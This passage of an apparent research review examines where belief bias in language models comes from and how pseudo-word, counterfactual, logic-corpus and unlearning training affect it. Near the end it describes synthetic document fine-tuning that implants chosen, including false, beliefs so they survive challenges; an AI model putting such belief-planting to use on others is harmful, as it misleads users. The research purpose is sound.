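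The base model clearly matters more here, but a silhouette of 0.104 still indicates weak grouping. Models with the same base were on average only about 11% closer together than models with different bases. Replacing the single scores with 6,000 scores for individual scenarios gave silhouettes of 0.066 and 0.034. Both were statistically significant, so the instruction data had a detectable effect too.

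They repeated this analysis on six versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that other groups had tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, another set of conversations. The silhouette was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data. These two base models are much more alike in design than OLMo and T5, and the other groups had tuned all of the models' weights, so the result doesn't depend on the setup of the main experiment. But the 6,000 scores cover 30 biases in management decisions, such as anchoring and loss aversion, and not belief bias.

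### How much follows for content bias

Only one of the 32 scores, belief-valid, measures a content bias, so the clustering could have come out the same whatever happened to belief bias. The evidence that content bias comes from pretraining is therefore mostly the twelve runs in the table above.

Those runs are limited evidence because they mostly failed to reproduce the effect they were meant to explain. To save computing power, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small number of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The new T5 models recovered more than 85% of the original improvement on MMLU but only about a quarter of the rise in the belief-valid score. Changing the method and amount of tuning shifted T5's belief-valid score by 0.40, compared with 0.02 for changing the dataset. Full tuning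 on all of Flan may affect belief bias in a way that the lighter version doesn't.

The opposite signs for OLMo and T5 may also have little to do with belief. With the original tuning, OLMo's belief-invalid score rose from 0.00 to 0.53, while its belief-valid score fell. Both changes would occur if tuned OLMo accepted nonsense arguments more readily than real ones. That tendency raises the first score and lowers the second by the same amount, so adding the two cancels it out. The sum rose from 0.04 to 0.21 for OLMo and from 0.00 to 0.89 for T5. By this measure, instruction tuning increased belief bias in both models, though far more in T5, which agrees with the 2023 results.

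The swap could not have detected an increase of this kind, because it only compares one instruction dataset with another. If almost any instruction data raises the bias, exchanging Tulu-2 for Flan makes no difference. The natural score to check was the belief-invalid score, which was higher in the original tuned versions of GPT-3, T5, Mistral and OLMo than in their base models. The researchers left it out of the 32 and kept the belief-valid score, which had moved in opposite directions in the two models.

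"Pretraining" also covers several differences between the two models in this experiment. OLMo learned to predict the next piece of text, while T5 learned to fill in gaps, and they differ in architecture, size and training text. Each model comes from a single pretraining run, so some of the difference in bias could be due to chance. The experiment changed the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different corpora, which they acknowledge could strengthen their claims, but judged it too costly. They found that differences in bias tend to follow the base model. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, cites them for the stronger claim that models inherit cognitive biases from human errors in the training text. Cross-tuning does not test that claim, which is one candidate explanation for content bias.

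Swapping Tulu-2 and Flan also doesn't show what data designed to separate validity from plausibility could do, since both are general-purpose datasets. Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, fine-tuned models directly on syllogisms, and training on pseudo-words goes further by removing the content.

### Other biases, stage by stage

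Whether a bias comes from pretraining or fine-tuning varies from bias to bias. Some developers now publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, so researchers can see when a bias appears.

Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints and found that most of the increase in social stereotyping in OLMo 2 1B came in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also acquiring basic language skills. The model's preferences soon began to correlate with how often the stereotyped words occurred together in its training text. Later training stages changed the strength of some stereotypes but not where in the network they arose. To test this, the researchers disrupted the tuned model's processing of the word for a social group, then restored one internal activation at a time. Activations from the base model worked about as well as the tuned model's own.

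An optimism bias about research proposals also seems to exist before tuning. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), the base version of a Qwen3.5 model recognised 19.0% of the unsound proposals, and the tuned version recognised 19.2%.

By contrast, *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct's preference for harmless options stayed flat through the first stage of fine-tuning, then jumped when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse chat responses. The preference did not appear in a sister model that went through the same kinds of training but with pairs that compared the quality of reasoning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) likewise attributes models' susceptibility to cues, such as a user's suggested answer, largely to tuning.

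Belief bias could plausibly come from both stages. A model learns facts about dogs and canines mostly in pretraining, but it may learn how to respond when asked to judge validity mostly in fine-tuning. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) offers some support for pretraining's role. It identifies a mechanism that language models use for syllogisms regardless of content, and suggests that beliefs acquired in pretraining may contaminate this mechanism through additional components that carry world knowledge. It does not show when the contamination begins, because that would require a series of checkpoints.

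### Following belief bias through training

Searches of preprints up to November 2026 found no study that follows belief bias through pretraining checkpoints or traces it to particular documents. A checkpoint study would be hard to run with syllogisms because early checkpoints, like the base models above, can't judge them. Yahia and colleagues had to drop a question-answering test of stereotypes because early checkpoints often failed to give a usable answer, even when given five examples. The simple comparison problems from the 2022 study may work better, because a model's confidence on them can show an effect that its accuracy doesn't.

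Tracing the bias to particular documents is even harder. The usual tool is the influence function, which estimates how retraining a model without a given example would change its predictions. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a document can score highly because of a feature that merely accompanies the one under study. For example, a document containing a valid argument with a true conclusion might score highly for its influence on a biased judgement because the conclusion is true, or just because the document contains "all", "some" and "therefore". The paper tests the method by splitting a corpus into documents with and without a chosen property, so the right answer is known in advance.

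Retraining is the more direct check, but it takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU hours for retraining. There may also be no small set of documents that causes the bias. If the bias comes from how often valid arguments have true conclusions across the whole corpus, each document contributes very little.

Pretraining can be changed on a small scale, however. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four 254-million-parameter models of the same design on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. One started directly on the text. The others were first trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, bracket patterns or simple algorithms. The logic data included rules for syllogisms, with symbols renamed at random so that the model could not rely on particular ones.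 On 17 elementary language tasks, the model that started with logic reached 87.4% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for the one that started with text. The early logic training also left differences in the model's internal organisation that lasted throughout the later training on text.

A belief-bias test on these four models would compare different pretraining with the architecture held fixed, which cross-tuning could not do. Researchers could run a similar test on the 25 existing models that Yahia and colleagues used to study mixtures of training text. At about a billion parameters each, those models may be too weak at syllogisms for accuracy to reveal much, so a first test would probably have to use easier inferences and measure confidence.

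## Does training on invented words teach form without content?

Models may learn from ordinary text that valid arguments tend to have true conclusions. One way to prevent or undo this is to train them on arguments made of pseudo-words, invented words without meaning. For example, "All schluiev are cycleewn, and no cycleewn are tsaongly, so no schluiev are tsaongly" is valid, and a model cannot have beliefs about schluiev. If every training example is like this, only an argument's form can predict the right answer.

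Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, give a related reason for varying the content of training examples. Suppose a model sees the rule "if F is true and F implies G, then G is true" only in examples about the Earth. Those examples fit a narrower rule about the Earth as well as they fit the general one. People usually infer the general rule, but a language model may not. Examples with arbitrary content rule out the narrower one.

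### Fine-tuning on pseudo-words

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested the idea in 2024, a year before the paper that defined CE. They gave models two premises and nine possible answers in random order: the eight statements that can relate the two outer terms, and "Nothing follows". By their count, 27 of the 64 types of premise pair have at least one valid conclusion, and "Nothing follows" is correct for the other 37. People get about 45% of the first group right and 41% of the second.

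For training, the researchers filled the 64 types with pseudo-words from a vocabulary of 4,000. Each pass through the data contained one example of each type, with different words each time, and training ran for up to 100 passes. They used LoRA, as in the cross-tuning experiment, and kept the version of the model that did best on 64 further examples with pseudo-words not used in training.

The main test used real words. The researchers used ten sets of related terms, such as siameses, cats and felines, to make 640 believable syllogisms, ten for each type. They also wrote 270 unbelievable ones, whose conclusions followed logically but were false, using only the 27 valid types.

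They compared fine-tuning with two prompting methods, which leave a model's weights unchanged. In zero-shot prompting, the model wrote a short chain of thought before answering. In the other, the prompt contained five solved examples made of pseudo-words, either of the same type as the test item or of different types. The models were Pythia-1.4B, a small research model, and Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, both without instruction tuning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the last column is the believable score minus the unbelievable score.

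| Model and method | "Nothing follows" is correct | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, zero-shot | 0.83 | 70.74 | 52.59 | 18.15 |
| LLaMA, examples of other types | 1.85 | 67.53 | 62.96 | 4.57 |
| LLaMA, examples of the same type | 1.39 | 77.16 | 73.09 | 4.07 |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned | 97.13 | 94.94 | 99.38 | −4.44 |
| Pythia, zero-shot | 1.94 | 31.11 | 32.96 | −1.85 |
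| Pythia, examples of other types | 1.57 | 37.41 | 32.72 | 4.69 |
| Pythia, examples of the same type | 7.13 | 43.07 | 36.91 | 6.16 |
| Pythia, fine-tuned | 93.98 | 91.48 | 90.74 | 0.74 |

Training on meaningless words carried over to real ones. Fine-tuned LLaMA was nearly always right, and it no longer did worse when the correct conclusion was false. Pythia's result is weaker evidence about bias because, before fine-tuning, the model was mostly wrong and did no worse when the correct conclusion was false.

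LLaMA's original gap may also have been smaller than 18 points. The models could give several answers, and in the main results a response is correct if any of its conclusions is correct. In an appendix that counts only the first answer, the original gap is about 7 points. However, zero-shot LLaMA's accuracy on unbelievable syllogisms is 57.04% in the appendix and 52.59% in the main results, which is impossible if both figures describe the same responses, because the appendix uses stricter scoring.

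The lenient scoring overstates Pythia's accuracy. After fine-tuning, 73.91% of its responses to believable syllogisms were self-contradictory, up from 18.91%. Most of these responses combined "Nothing follows" with some other conclusion, so they could count as correct whether or not the premises had a valid conclusion. If only the first answer counts, Pythia's best run is 62.59% accurate on valid, believable syllogisms. Fine-tuned LLaMA contradicted itself in only 0.31% of responses.

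LLaMA's first answers are better evidence that its bias fell than the near-perfect scores in the table, which include too few errors for a gap of more than about 6 points between believable and unbelievable arguments. On first answers alone, the best fine-tuned LLaMA scored 81.11% on believable arguments and 90.00% on unbelievable ones. It made enough errors for a gap of up to 29 points, but it did better on the unbelievable arguments, the opposite of belief bias. This reversal may be noise, since the believable score in the main results had a standard deviation of 7.18 points over three training runs.

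In another analysis, Bertolazzi and colleagues counted how often a model gave a believable conclusion when the correct one was unbelievable, and how often it did the reverse. For LLaMA, these rates were 22.10% and 11.66% before fine-tuning, and 4.28% and 1.06% after. They interpreted this as showing no content bias after fine-tuning, but the remaining errors still favoured believable conclusions. This preference may not be real, because another language model labelled the conclusions as believable or unbelievable, and it agreed with human labels only 93.42% of the time.

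### What the tests left out

The study measured the effect of plausibility only on valid arguments, because it had no unbelievable syllogisms for the 37 types without a valid conclusion. That is a serious omission, since people's most common belief-biased error is accepting an invalid argument with a believable conclusion.

Fine-tuned LLaMA did learn to answer "Nothing follows" when the tempting conclusions were believable, but this improvement may have little to do with belief. Before fine-tuning, 83% of its errors on these items fitted atmosphere theory, the psychological theory that people choose a conclusion worded like the premises. Two premises with "all" suggest a conclusion with "all", a premise with "some" suggests a conclusion with "some", and a premise with "no" suggests a negative conclusion. This heuristic ignores what the nouns mean and never produces "Nothing follows". Much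 of what LLaMA learned may therefore have been to stop using the heuristic and to choose an option it had almost never chosen before.

The fine-tuned models were less accurate on longer arguments. In the 28 types with at least one "all" premise, Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced that premise with a chain. For example, "All schluiev are cycleewn" became "All schluiev are gleows" and "All gleows are cycleewn". This adds premises without changing the conclusion. Fine-tuned LLaMA's accuracy fell from 99.05% with two premises to 94.17% with three and 85.36% with four. Pythia's fell from 83.33% to 53.57%. Both still did better than without fine-tuning, but the researchers acknowledged that the models may have learned a sophisticated form of pattern matching instead of the rules of inference.

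These longer arguments used only pseudo-words, so they could not show a content bias. Real words would have made a more revealing test, because at 85% accuracy there are enough errors for a bias to show.

### The missing comparison

The experiment's biggest omission is that no model received the same fine-tuning with real words. Fine-tuning taught LLaMA the answer format, the use of "Nothing follows" and the logic of 64 types of premise pair. Any of these could have narrowed the gap between believable and unbelievable conclusions, whatever words the examples used. Bertolazzi and colleagues called for further comparisons, including one with random real words.

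There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that pseudo-words are the best choice. Suppose a simple model calculates the log-odds that an argument is valid as

z = b + w₁F + w₂P

where F is the form cue and P is plausibility, which is 1 for a plausible conclusion, −1 for an implausible one and 0 for a meaningless one. The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much each cue counts, and b is a constant preference for one answer. Let q be the probability the model gives to "valid", and let y be 1 if the argument is valid and 0 if it is not. The usual training loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Its slope with respect to the plausibility weight is

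∂L/∂w₂ = (q − y)P

Training changes a weight in proportion to this slope. With pseudo-words, P is always 0, so the slope is 0 and training leaves the plausibility weight unchanged. The model learns to read form better, and the stronger form cue usually outweighs plausibility. As in the earlier worked example, the bias then almost disappears from the answers but returns when the form is hard to read.

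Training on arguments with real words can reduce a model's reliance on plausibility. If plausible conclusions are equally common among valid and invalid arguments, relying on plausibility causes errors, and gradient descent reduces the weight the model gives it towards zero. Counterfactual examples, which pair correct reasoning with false statements, can reduce that weight more strongly.

A real network does not store form and plausibility in two separate weights, so practice with pseudo-words could change circuits that also process real words and reduce the influence of plausibility. Testing this would require fine-tuning copies of the same model on the same argument types, one with pseudo-words, one with random real words, and one with a balanced mixture of believable and unbelievable statements. If the pseudo-word model matched the balanced one on short arguments but showed more bias on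 long ones, the simple calculation would describe the pseudo-word model well.

### Placeholders and logical notation

The SemEval-2026 systems provide some indirect evidence. The teams shared a balanced training set that used real words, and several added examples with the content removed.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with extra examples in which abstract placeholders replace the real entities, much as "All cats are animals" might become "All A are B". The model reached 96.34% accuracy on the English test, or seven errors in 191 arguments, with a total content effect of 2.15. By Kartáč and colleagues' formula, an unbiased system with this accuracy should score about 3.1 by chance, so the result gives no sign of remaining content bias.

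It is less clear how much the placeholders contributed. Li and colleagues found this training more robust than several alternatives, including prompting, structured chain of thought and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Those alternatives differ from it in much more than the words, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the placeholders. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, compared otherwise matching multilingual systems with and without symbolic examples. Accuracy and total content effect each differed by about one point at most.

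Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct comparison in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*. They fine-tuned Flan-T5-large, a model with fewer than a billion parameters, on the task's arguments in English, in logical notation or in both. They used ChatGPT to translate the English into first-order logic, a standard notation for statements such as "for every x, if x is a car, then x is a vehicle", and a program to convert the result into several other notations. In a second series of runs, they started with a model already trained on FOLIO, a dataset of more varied logic problems.

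| Training text | Accuracy | Total content effect | Accuracy, FOLIO first | Total content effect, FOLIO first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.05% | 9.57 | 93.19% | 9.57 |
| English and first-order logic | 89.00% | 10.68 | 90.57% | 8.55 |
| First-order logic | 61.25% | 31.25 | 66.49% | 3.50 |

English alone did about as well as the mixture. Adding logic raised the content effect by about one point in the first series and lowered it by about one in the second. With 191 test items, chance could easily produce either change. Abi Akl and colleagues concluded that formal notation can reduce content bias. The mixture did have the higher combined score under the competition's scoring in the second series, but only by 27.80 to 27.74.

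The low score of 3.50 for logic alone is also weak evidence. That model was right only 66.49% of the time, and an unbiased system with this accuracy would score nearly 8 on average by chance. Two other notations combined with English did no better than English alone in the first series.

The FOLIO-trained models' errors looked much like human belief bias. Most came from accepting invalid arguments, and most involved plausible content. Translating an argument into logic doesn't necessarily remove its content, since a formula can keep English words as labels, as in Car(x) and Vehicle(x). Placeholders and pseudo-words remove more of the content.

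Another approach is to make a model identify an argument's form explicitly. In *Thinking in Schemas*, Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models to work out the logical schema from the premises and then apply it to the actual words. They report higher accuracy and a substantially lower content effect than with existing methods. This training also teaches a reasoning procedure, so the improvement can't be attributed to abstract content alone.

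### Synthetic logic corpora

Morishita and colleagues trained models on far more logic than the syllogism experiments used. Their program generates a proof in logical symbols, then turns it into English by choosing sentence templates and filling them with randomly combined words. It also adds distractors, some of which look like useful premises but lack a necessary condition. The model receives the premises and a hypothesis, and learns to write the steps that prove or disprove it.

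Their first corpus, Formal Logic Deduction (FLD), from 2023, used about 15,000 words and 13 rules of deduction. The 2024 version, FLD×2, has about 100,000 words and 50 rules. Most of the words are real, since they come from WordNet, a large dictionary database, but the program combines them without regard to truth. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggested similar training on random real words, but FLD×2 has longer proofs and many more kinds of inference.

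After training on 100,000 examples from FLD×2, LLaMA-3.1 8B and 70B were tested on 31 existing benchmarks. Average accuracy on logical reasoning rose from 42.8% to 52.2% for the 8B model and from 57.4% to 66.1% for the 70B model. Scores in mathematics and programming also improved, so the training taught more than the style of the synthetic examples.

The researchers trained the 8B model on versions of the corpus that each lacked one feature, to find out which features mattered. Its average logic score stayed at 52.2% when the vocabulary was cut from about 100,000 words to 100. The score fell to 49.9% without the distractors and to 50.4% with only two rules of deduction. For logical accuracy, seeing when a conclusion doesn't follow mattered more than seeing many different words. But the program combined even the 100 words arbitrarily, so their meanings could not predict the answer. The comparison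 therefore tested the effect of varied content, while a test of belief bias would need to vary whether content predicts validity.

Morishita and colleagues reported accuracy on each benchmark but did not compare accuracy on arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. Some of their results can't show whether content bias fell, because using knowledge improves scores on those benchmarks. In one problem, the premise is that a woman is dancing, and the model must infer that she is moving, which requires a fact about dancing that the premise doesn't state. Average accuracy on natural language inference rose from 65.4% to 70.7% for the 8B model, and the researchers took this as evidence that the models could combine their new logical skills with knowledge from pretraining.

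The researchers protected that knowledge by training with Recall Adam, an optimiser that discourages a model's weights from moving far from their pretrained values. Models trained without it did worse than models with no logic training, probably because the arbitrary statements displaced real facts. This forgetting could also be a problem for belief-bias tests, because a model that forgets that labradors are dogs may show less content bias simply because it no longer knows which conclusions are true.

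Morishita and colleagues released their trained model and corpus, so other researchers could test the model for belief bias without repeating the training. They would also need to measure its factual knowledge, to check that any fall in bias did not come from forgetting facts.

### Abstract data before language

Other researchers use *procedural pretraining*, which trains models on abstract sequences generated by simple algorithms, such as sorted lists or nested brackets, before any natural language. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) suggests that such data could teach reasoning independently of particular meanings. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models of up to 1.3 billion parameters learned language, code and mathematics better when procedural data made up the first 0.1–0.3% of training. It describes separating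 knowledge from reasoning as a promise of the method, not something already achieved.

The formal-logic pretraining by Cheng and colleagues is closest to the problem of belief bias, because 77 of its 247 types of inference rule come from the logic of syllogisms and related arguments. After the logic stage, they discarded the model's representations of the individual symbols and kept only the network that processes them, so whatever carried over to English could not depend on what particular symbols stood for. They found better language skills but did not test reasoning in natural language, so their results don't show whether the model relies less on belief when it judges arguments.

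Lack of meaning alone does not make abstract data helpful. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, trained small models on a simulated stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. The models read a series of additions and removals and predicted what remained. This stage used about 1% as many tokens as the language training that followed. After language training and fine-tuning on each benchmark, these models scored higher on questions that require several dependent steps, by up to 3.9 points out of 100, than models with no abstract training. Training on a queue, in which the first item added is the first removed, left models worse at these questions than no abstract training, even though a queue is equally meaningless.

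The gains from the stack were also narrow. They appeared on questions where each step depended on the previous one, but not consistently on questions that required combining or comparing separate facts. Learning one abstract structure therefore doesn't give a model a general ability to reason by form. The questions also didn't test cases where the logical answer conflicted with common belief, so a model could improve on them and remain just as biased.

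The stack data also worked best when it came before the language data. Mixing the two was much less effective, and adding the stack data after pretraining gave no benefit. Yet Bertolazzi and colleagues got a large improvement by training on pseudo-words after pretraining. This is probably because they trained models on the same task they tested, whereas the skill learned from the stack data had to transfer to a different task. For a model that is already pretrained, training on arguments therefore seems more promising than training on unrelated abstract data.

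## Does training against belief, or changing the beliefs, reduce the errors?

The argument "All fish have gills, all swallows are fish, so all swallows have gills" is valid, but its conclusion is false. A model with the false belief that swallows are fish may tell a user that swallows have gills. A model with the true belief that they are birds may make a different error, judging the argument invalid because its conclusion conflicts with that belief.

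Researchers have tried two interventions relevant to these errors. The first trains a model on correct reasoning from statements it disbelieves, without changing its beliefs, and the second changes the beliefs.

### Attestation bias

The first intervention builds on work on natural language inference. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) found that models tend to predict that a premise entails a hypothesis when they recognise the hypothesis as true, whatever the premise is. They call this attestation bias because they think it arises when the training text attests the hypothesis in some way. They identified the hypotheses a model recognised by showing it each one without a premise and asking whether it was true, false or unknown.

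Their test items depend on what verbs mean, so they don't measure validity in the strict sense. If Google bought YouTube, then Google owns YouTube, but because of the meaning of "bought", not the argument's form. As with strict validity, though, whether the hypothesis is true is irrelevant to whether it follows, so attestation bias is closely related to belief bias.

In the main test, McKenna and colleagues replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one, so that the hypothesis rarely followed. For example, being Governor of Texas makes George Bush a politician from Texas, but residing there does not. GPT-3.5 answered "entails" 41.3% of the time when it labelled the hypothesis true, compared with 18.8% when it did not. LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B, which had no instruction tuning, were also about twice as likely to make this mistake when they labelled the hypothesis true. A manual check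 found that 9.6% of the new premises entailed the hypothesis by accident, so some apparent mistakes were correct answers, but this probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore the truth of the statements barely helped. Its two error rates fell to 39.0% and 17.6%, so the gap between them shrank only from 22.5 to 21.4 points. The instruction mostly made the model slightly less likely to answer "entails" overall.

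*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) also finds models answering from memory. When models answered yes/no biomedical questions without the passages that contained the evidence, they kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the more common answer, so the wording probably didn't reveal the answers. The models most likely used what they already knew about medicine. Answering from memory works well when the right answers are also true, so such a benchmark can't show whether a model would follow a passage that contradicts its beliefs.

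### Training on counterfactual examples

In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce attestation bias by fine-tuning. An entailment graph is a network of verb phrases, with an arrow from one phrase to another if the first entails the second, as "buys" entails "owns". Programs extract these graphs from large collections of text without human labels. The graphs also record the type of thing each phrase applies to, such as a person or a company.

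The researchers turned the arrows into counterfactual examples by filling in the phrases with specific names that made the statements false. One such example would be "If Lego bought Toyota, then Lego owns Toyota." As with pseudo-words, the model has no true statement to recognise, but here it has relevant beliefs, and they contradict the hypothesis. The hypothesis followed in 5,500 examples and did not follow in another 5,500.

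After fine-tuning on this data, four models made fewer false "entails" judgements when the premises were random. They also did better on the original inference tests and on altered versions with randomly chosen names. Changing the names is a useful check because models use familiar names to retrieve information learned in training. In the 2023 study, GPT-3.5 found 92.3% of the true entailments with the original names, but only 55.3% with randomly chosen common names.

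It is less clear that the false statements caused the improvement. Cheng, Li and colleagues ran a control with shuffled verb phrases, but did not train a model on the same entailments with true statements, so ordinary practice at drawing inferences might have produced some or all of the benefit. The pseudo-word experiment left the same question open.

False statements alone may also correct only half of the bias. In the simple model from the previous section, the log-odds of "valid" are z = b + w₁F + w₂P, where P is −1 for an implausible conclusion and 1 for a plausible one. If every training conclusion is implausible, whether or not it follows, the slopes of the loss for the constant b and the plausibility weight w₂ are

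∂L/∂b = q − y

∂L/∂w₂ = −(q − y)

These slopes are equal and opposite, so training raises one of b and w₂ by as much as it lowers the other, and their sum stays constant. For a plausible conclusion, z = (b + w₂) + w₁F, so the model remains as inclined to accept plausible conclusions as before, unless it also learns to detect the form better. Attestation bias is largely this inclination. Training data with both true and false conclusions, in equal proportions among valid and invalid arguments, would avoid the problem.

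Cheng, Li and colleagues found fewer errors on recognised hypotheses. If the simple model is roughly right, their language models had become better at relating hypotheses to premises, though plausibility may still have influenced them. But in a real network, training on false statements could also directly affect judgements about true ones.

### Word frequency as another shortcut

*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) identified another weakness in the counterfactual examples. Entailment often runs from a specific verb to a more general one, as from "whisper" to "talk", and general verbs tend to be more common. A model can therefore often guess correctly by answering "entails" when the hypothesis has the more common verb. McKenna and colleagues had already observed this frequency bias in 2023.

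In the counterfactual data, verbs in the hypotheses were on average 5.8 times as frequent as those in the premises when the hypothesis followed from the premise, and 0.3 times as frequent when it did not. In MNLI, a widely used inference dataset, the ratios were 1.05 and 0.95. Verb frequency was thus a much stronger cue for models in the counterfactual data, although a few very common verbs could have had a large effect on these averages.

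Cheng, Wang and Steedman divided an existing test into items where relying on frequency leads to the right answer and items where it leads to the wrong one. They compared models before and after fine-tuning on MNLI, on the older inference dataset RTE, and on the counterfactual data. The scores summarise performance across confidence thresholds, and guessing would score about 50.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA-3-8B, frequency helps | LLaMA-3-8B, frequency misleads | DeepSeek-8B, frequency helps | DeepSeek-8B, frequency misleads |
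|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.00 | 61.74 | 73.51 | 64.99 |
| RTE | 73.97 | 57.49 | 73.12 | 61.74 |
| MNLI | 72.33 | 58.91 | 74.09 | 61.85 |
| Counterfactual | 85.20 | 62.50 | 80.80 | 62.18 |

Fine-tuning on ordinary inference data barely changed scores on examples where frequency helped, and lowered them by about 3 to 4 points where frequency misled. Counterfactual training raised scores by 7 to 11 points where frequency helped, but where it misled, scores barely improved or fell slightly. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern, gaining 18.3 points where frequency helped and 1.6 where it misled. LLaMA-3-70B changed by about one point on each group.

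Much of the improvement on the original test may therefore come from models relying more on word frequency. Counterfactual training can weaken the link between truth and the right answer, but a model may learn another shortcut instead of learning to reason from the premise. To prevent this, researchers would have to balance both truth and word frequency across the two answers.

### Correcting the beliefs

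Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, took the second approach, changing the model's beliefs. They define a belief as any statement that a model treats as true, and they suspected that many wrong answers come from false beliefs. For example, a model might combine the fact that fish have gills with a description of swallows "swimming" through the air, and end up treating swallows as fish.

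To find the belief behind an answer, they gave the model the question and the answer and had it fill in the fact that connects them. Write x for the question, y for the answer and b for the belief. Their search looks for wording that makes

P(b | x) × P(y | x, b)

as large as possible. The first factor favours beliefs that the model is likely to produce after reading the question, and the second favours beliefs that lead to the given answer. The method does this once with the model's wrong answer and once with the correct answer, which gives it one belief to suppress and one to strengthen.

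In one test question, OLMo chose the gyrfalcon, an Arctic bird, as the animal best camouflaged in the Sahara. The correct answer was the horned viper. The search produced the belief that gyrfalcons are common in the Middle East and blend into the Sahara's sand.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It increases the loss on a text and so makes the text less likely, which is why researchers use it for "unlearning". Niwa and colleagues combined the two by maximising

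L(false belief, wrong answer) − ½ L(true belief, right answer)

where L is the average loss. This makes the false belief and wrong answer less likely, and the true belief and right answer more likely.

They tested the method on three models with about 7 billion parameters and three sets of general-knowledge and science questions. Before unlearning, each model answered training questions that had also appeared in its pretraining text. After unlearning, the models correctly answered 86.6–93.5% of the questions they had got wrong, but missed 3.9–10.6% of those they had got right. Most of their original answers were right, so overall accuracy on the training questions rose by only 0.7 to 3.6 points.

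On unseen questions, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 4.2 points. The paper's headline gain of up to 9.6 points is relative to an alternative method that suppressed the wrong answers but not the beliefs supporting them. That alternative lowered accuracy on unseen questions for every model and dataset, so including the beliefs seems to have helped the models generalise.

The search may not find the beliefs that the models actually used, because a model can fill in a plausible connecting fact even if it reached its answer another way. The method also treats a belief as false when it accompanies a wrong answer, so it may sometimes suppress a true statement. Niwa and colleagues left human evaluation of the beliefs to future work.

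None of these tests shows whether content bias fell. They measure knowledge of what is true, so a model does well on them by relying on accurate beliefs, but judging validity requires setting those beliefs aside.

### One argument, both interventions

The swallow argument shows why better beliefs don't remove content bias. Suppose a model combines plausibility with a weak cue about logical form, using the numbers from the earlier worked example with skewed training data.

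A second argument is that all birds have wings and all swallows have wings, so all swallows are birds. Its conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid because things other than birds could have wings. The table gives the probability that the model calls each argument valid.

| The model | Valid argument: swallows have gills | Invalid argument: swallows are birds |
|---|---|---|
| Believes swallows are fish | 84% | 6% |
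| Knows swallows are birds | 38% | 38% |
| Has either belief, but plausibility has no influence | 75% | 25% |

Correcting the false belief stops the model from generating the claim that swallows have gills. But the model now rejects the valid argument, which it used to accept, and is more likely to accept the invalid one, because its false belief had happened to favour the right answer in both cases.

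Correcting a model's beliefs could raise the measured content effect. Tests usually classify conclusions as plausible if they are factually true, so a model with false beliefs may favour conclusions that the test counts as implausible. This lowers the measured effect even though belief influences the model just as strongly.

Training on well-balanced counterfactual examples could move the model towards the bottom row, where it would accept the valid argument even if it knew that swallows are birds. But this training wouldn't correct a belief that swallows are fish, so the model could still reason correctly from that belief to the false conclusion that swallows have gills. To fix both errors, a developer also needs to correct the belief.

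Changing beliefs may be more useful for measuring content bias than for reducing it. Researchers could fine-tune a model to hold a new belief, give it the same argument before and after, and see whether its judgement of the argument's validity changes. The argument's wording and form couldn't explain a change because they would stay the same, but fine-tuning might affect the model in other ways.

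Synthetic document fine-tuning can change a model's beliefs by training it on generated articles, papers and other documents that treat a chosen statement as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) found that the documents work best when they state the claim directly and agree with each other, and that the apparent credibility of their sources makes little difference. According to Anthropic, beliefs implanted this way survive direct challenges and extended reasoning, whereas models that were only told in a prompt to accept a claim abandon it under pressure.

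### Side effects of training on false facts

Teaching a model false facts may make it worse at telling truth from falsehood in general. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* trained Llama-3 models on documents asserting one of three false claims: that cakes need frozen butter, that astronomers had found a particular new dwarf planet, or that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location. It then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to estimate how strongly the model represented 40 unrelated statements as true.

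Before training, the 8B model's average estimate was 0.88 higher for true statements than for false ones. The difference fell to 0.78 after training on the cake documents, 0.73 after the planet documents and 0.67 after the mathematics documents. Training on travel bookings or ordinary assistant conversations left it almost unchanged. However, training on ordinary mathematics problems lowered it to 0.75, about as much as training on the false claims did on average, so some of the effect may come from unfamiliar subject matter rather than falsehood.

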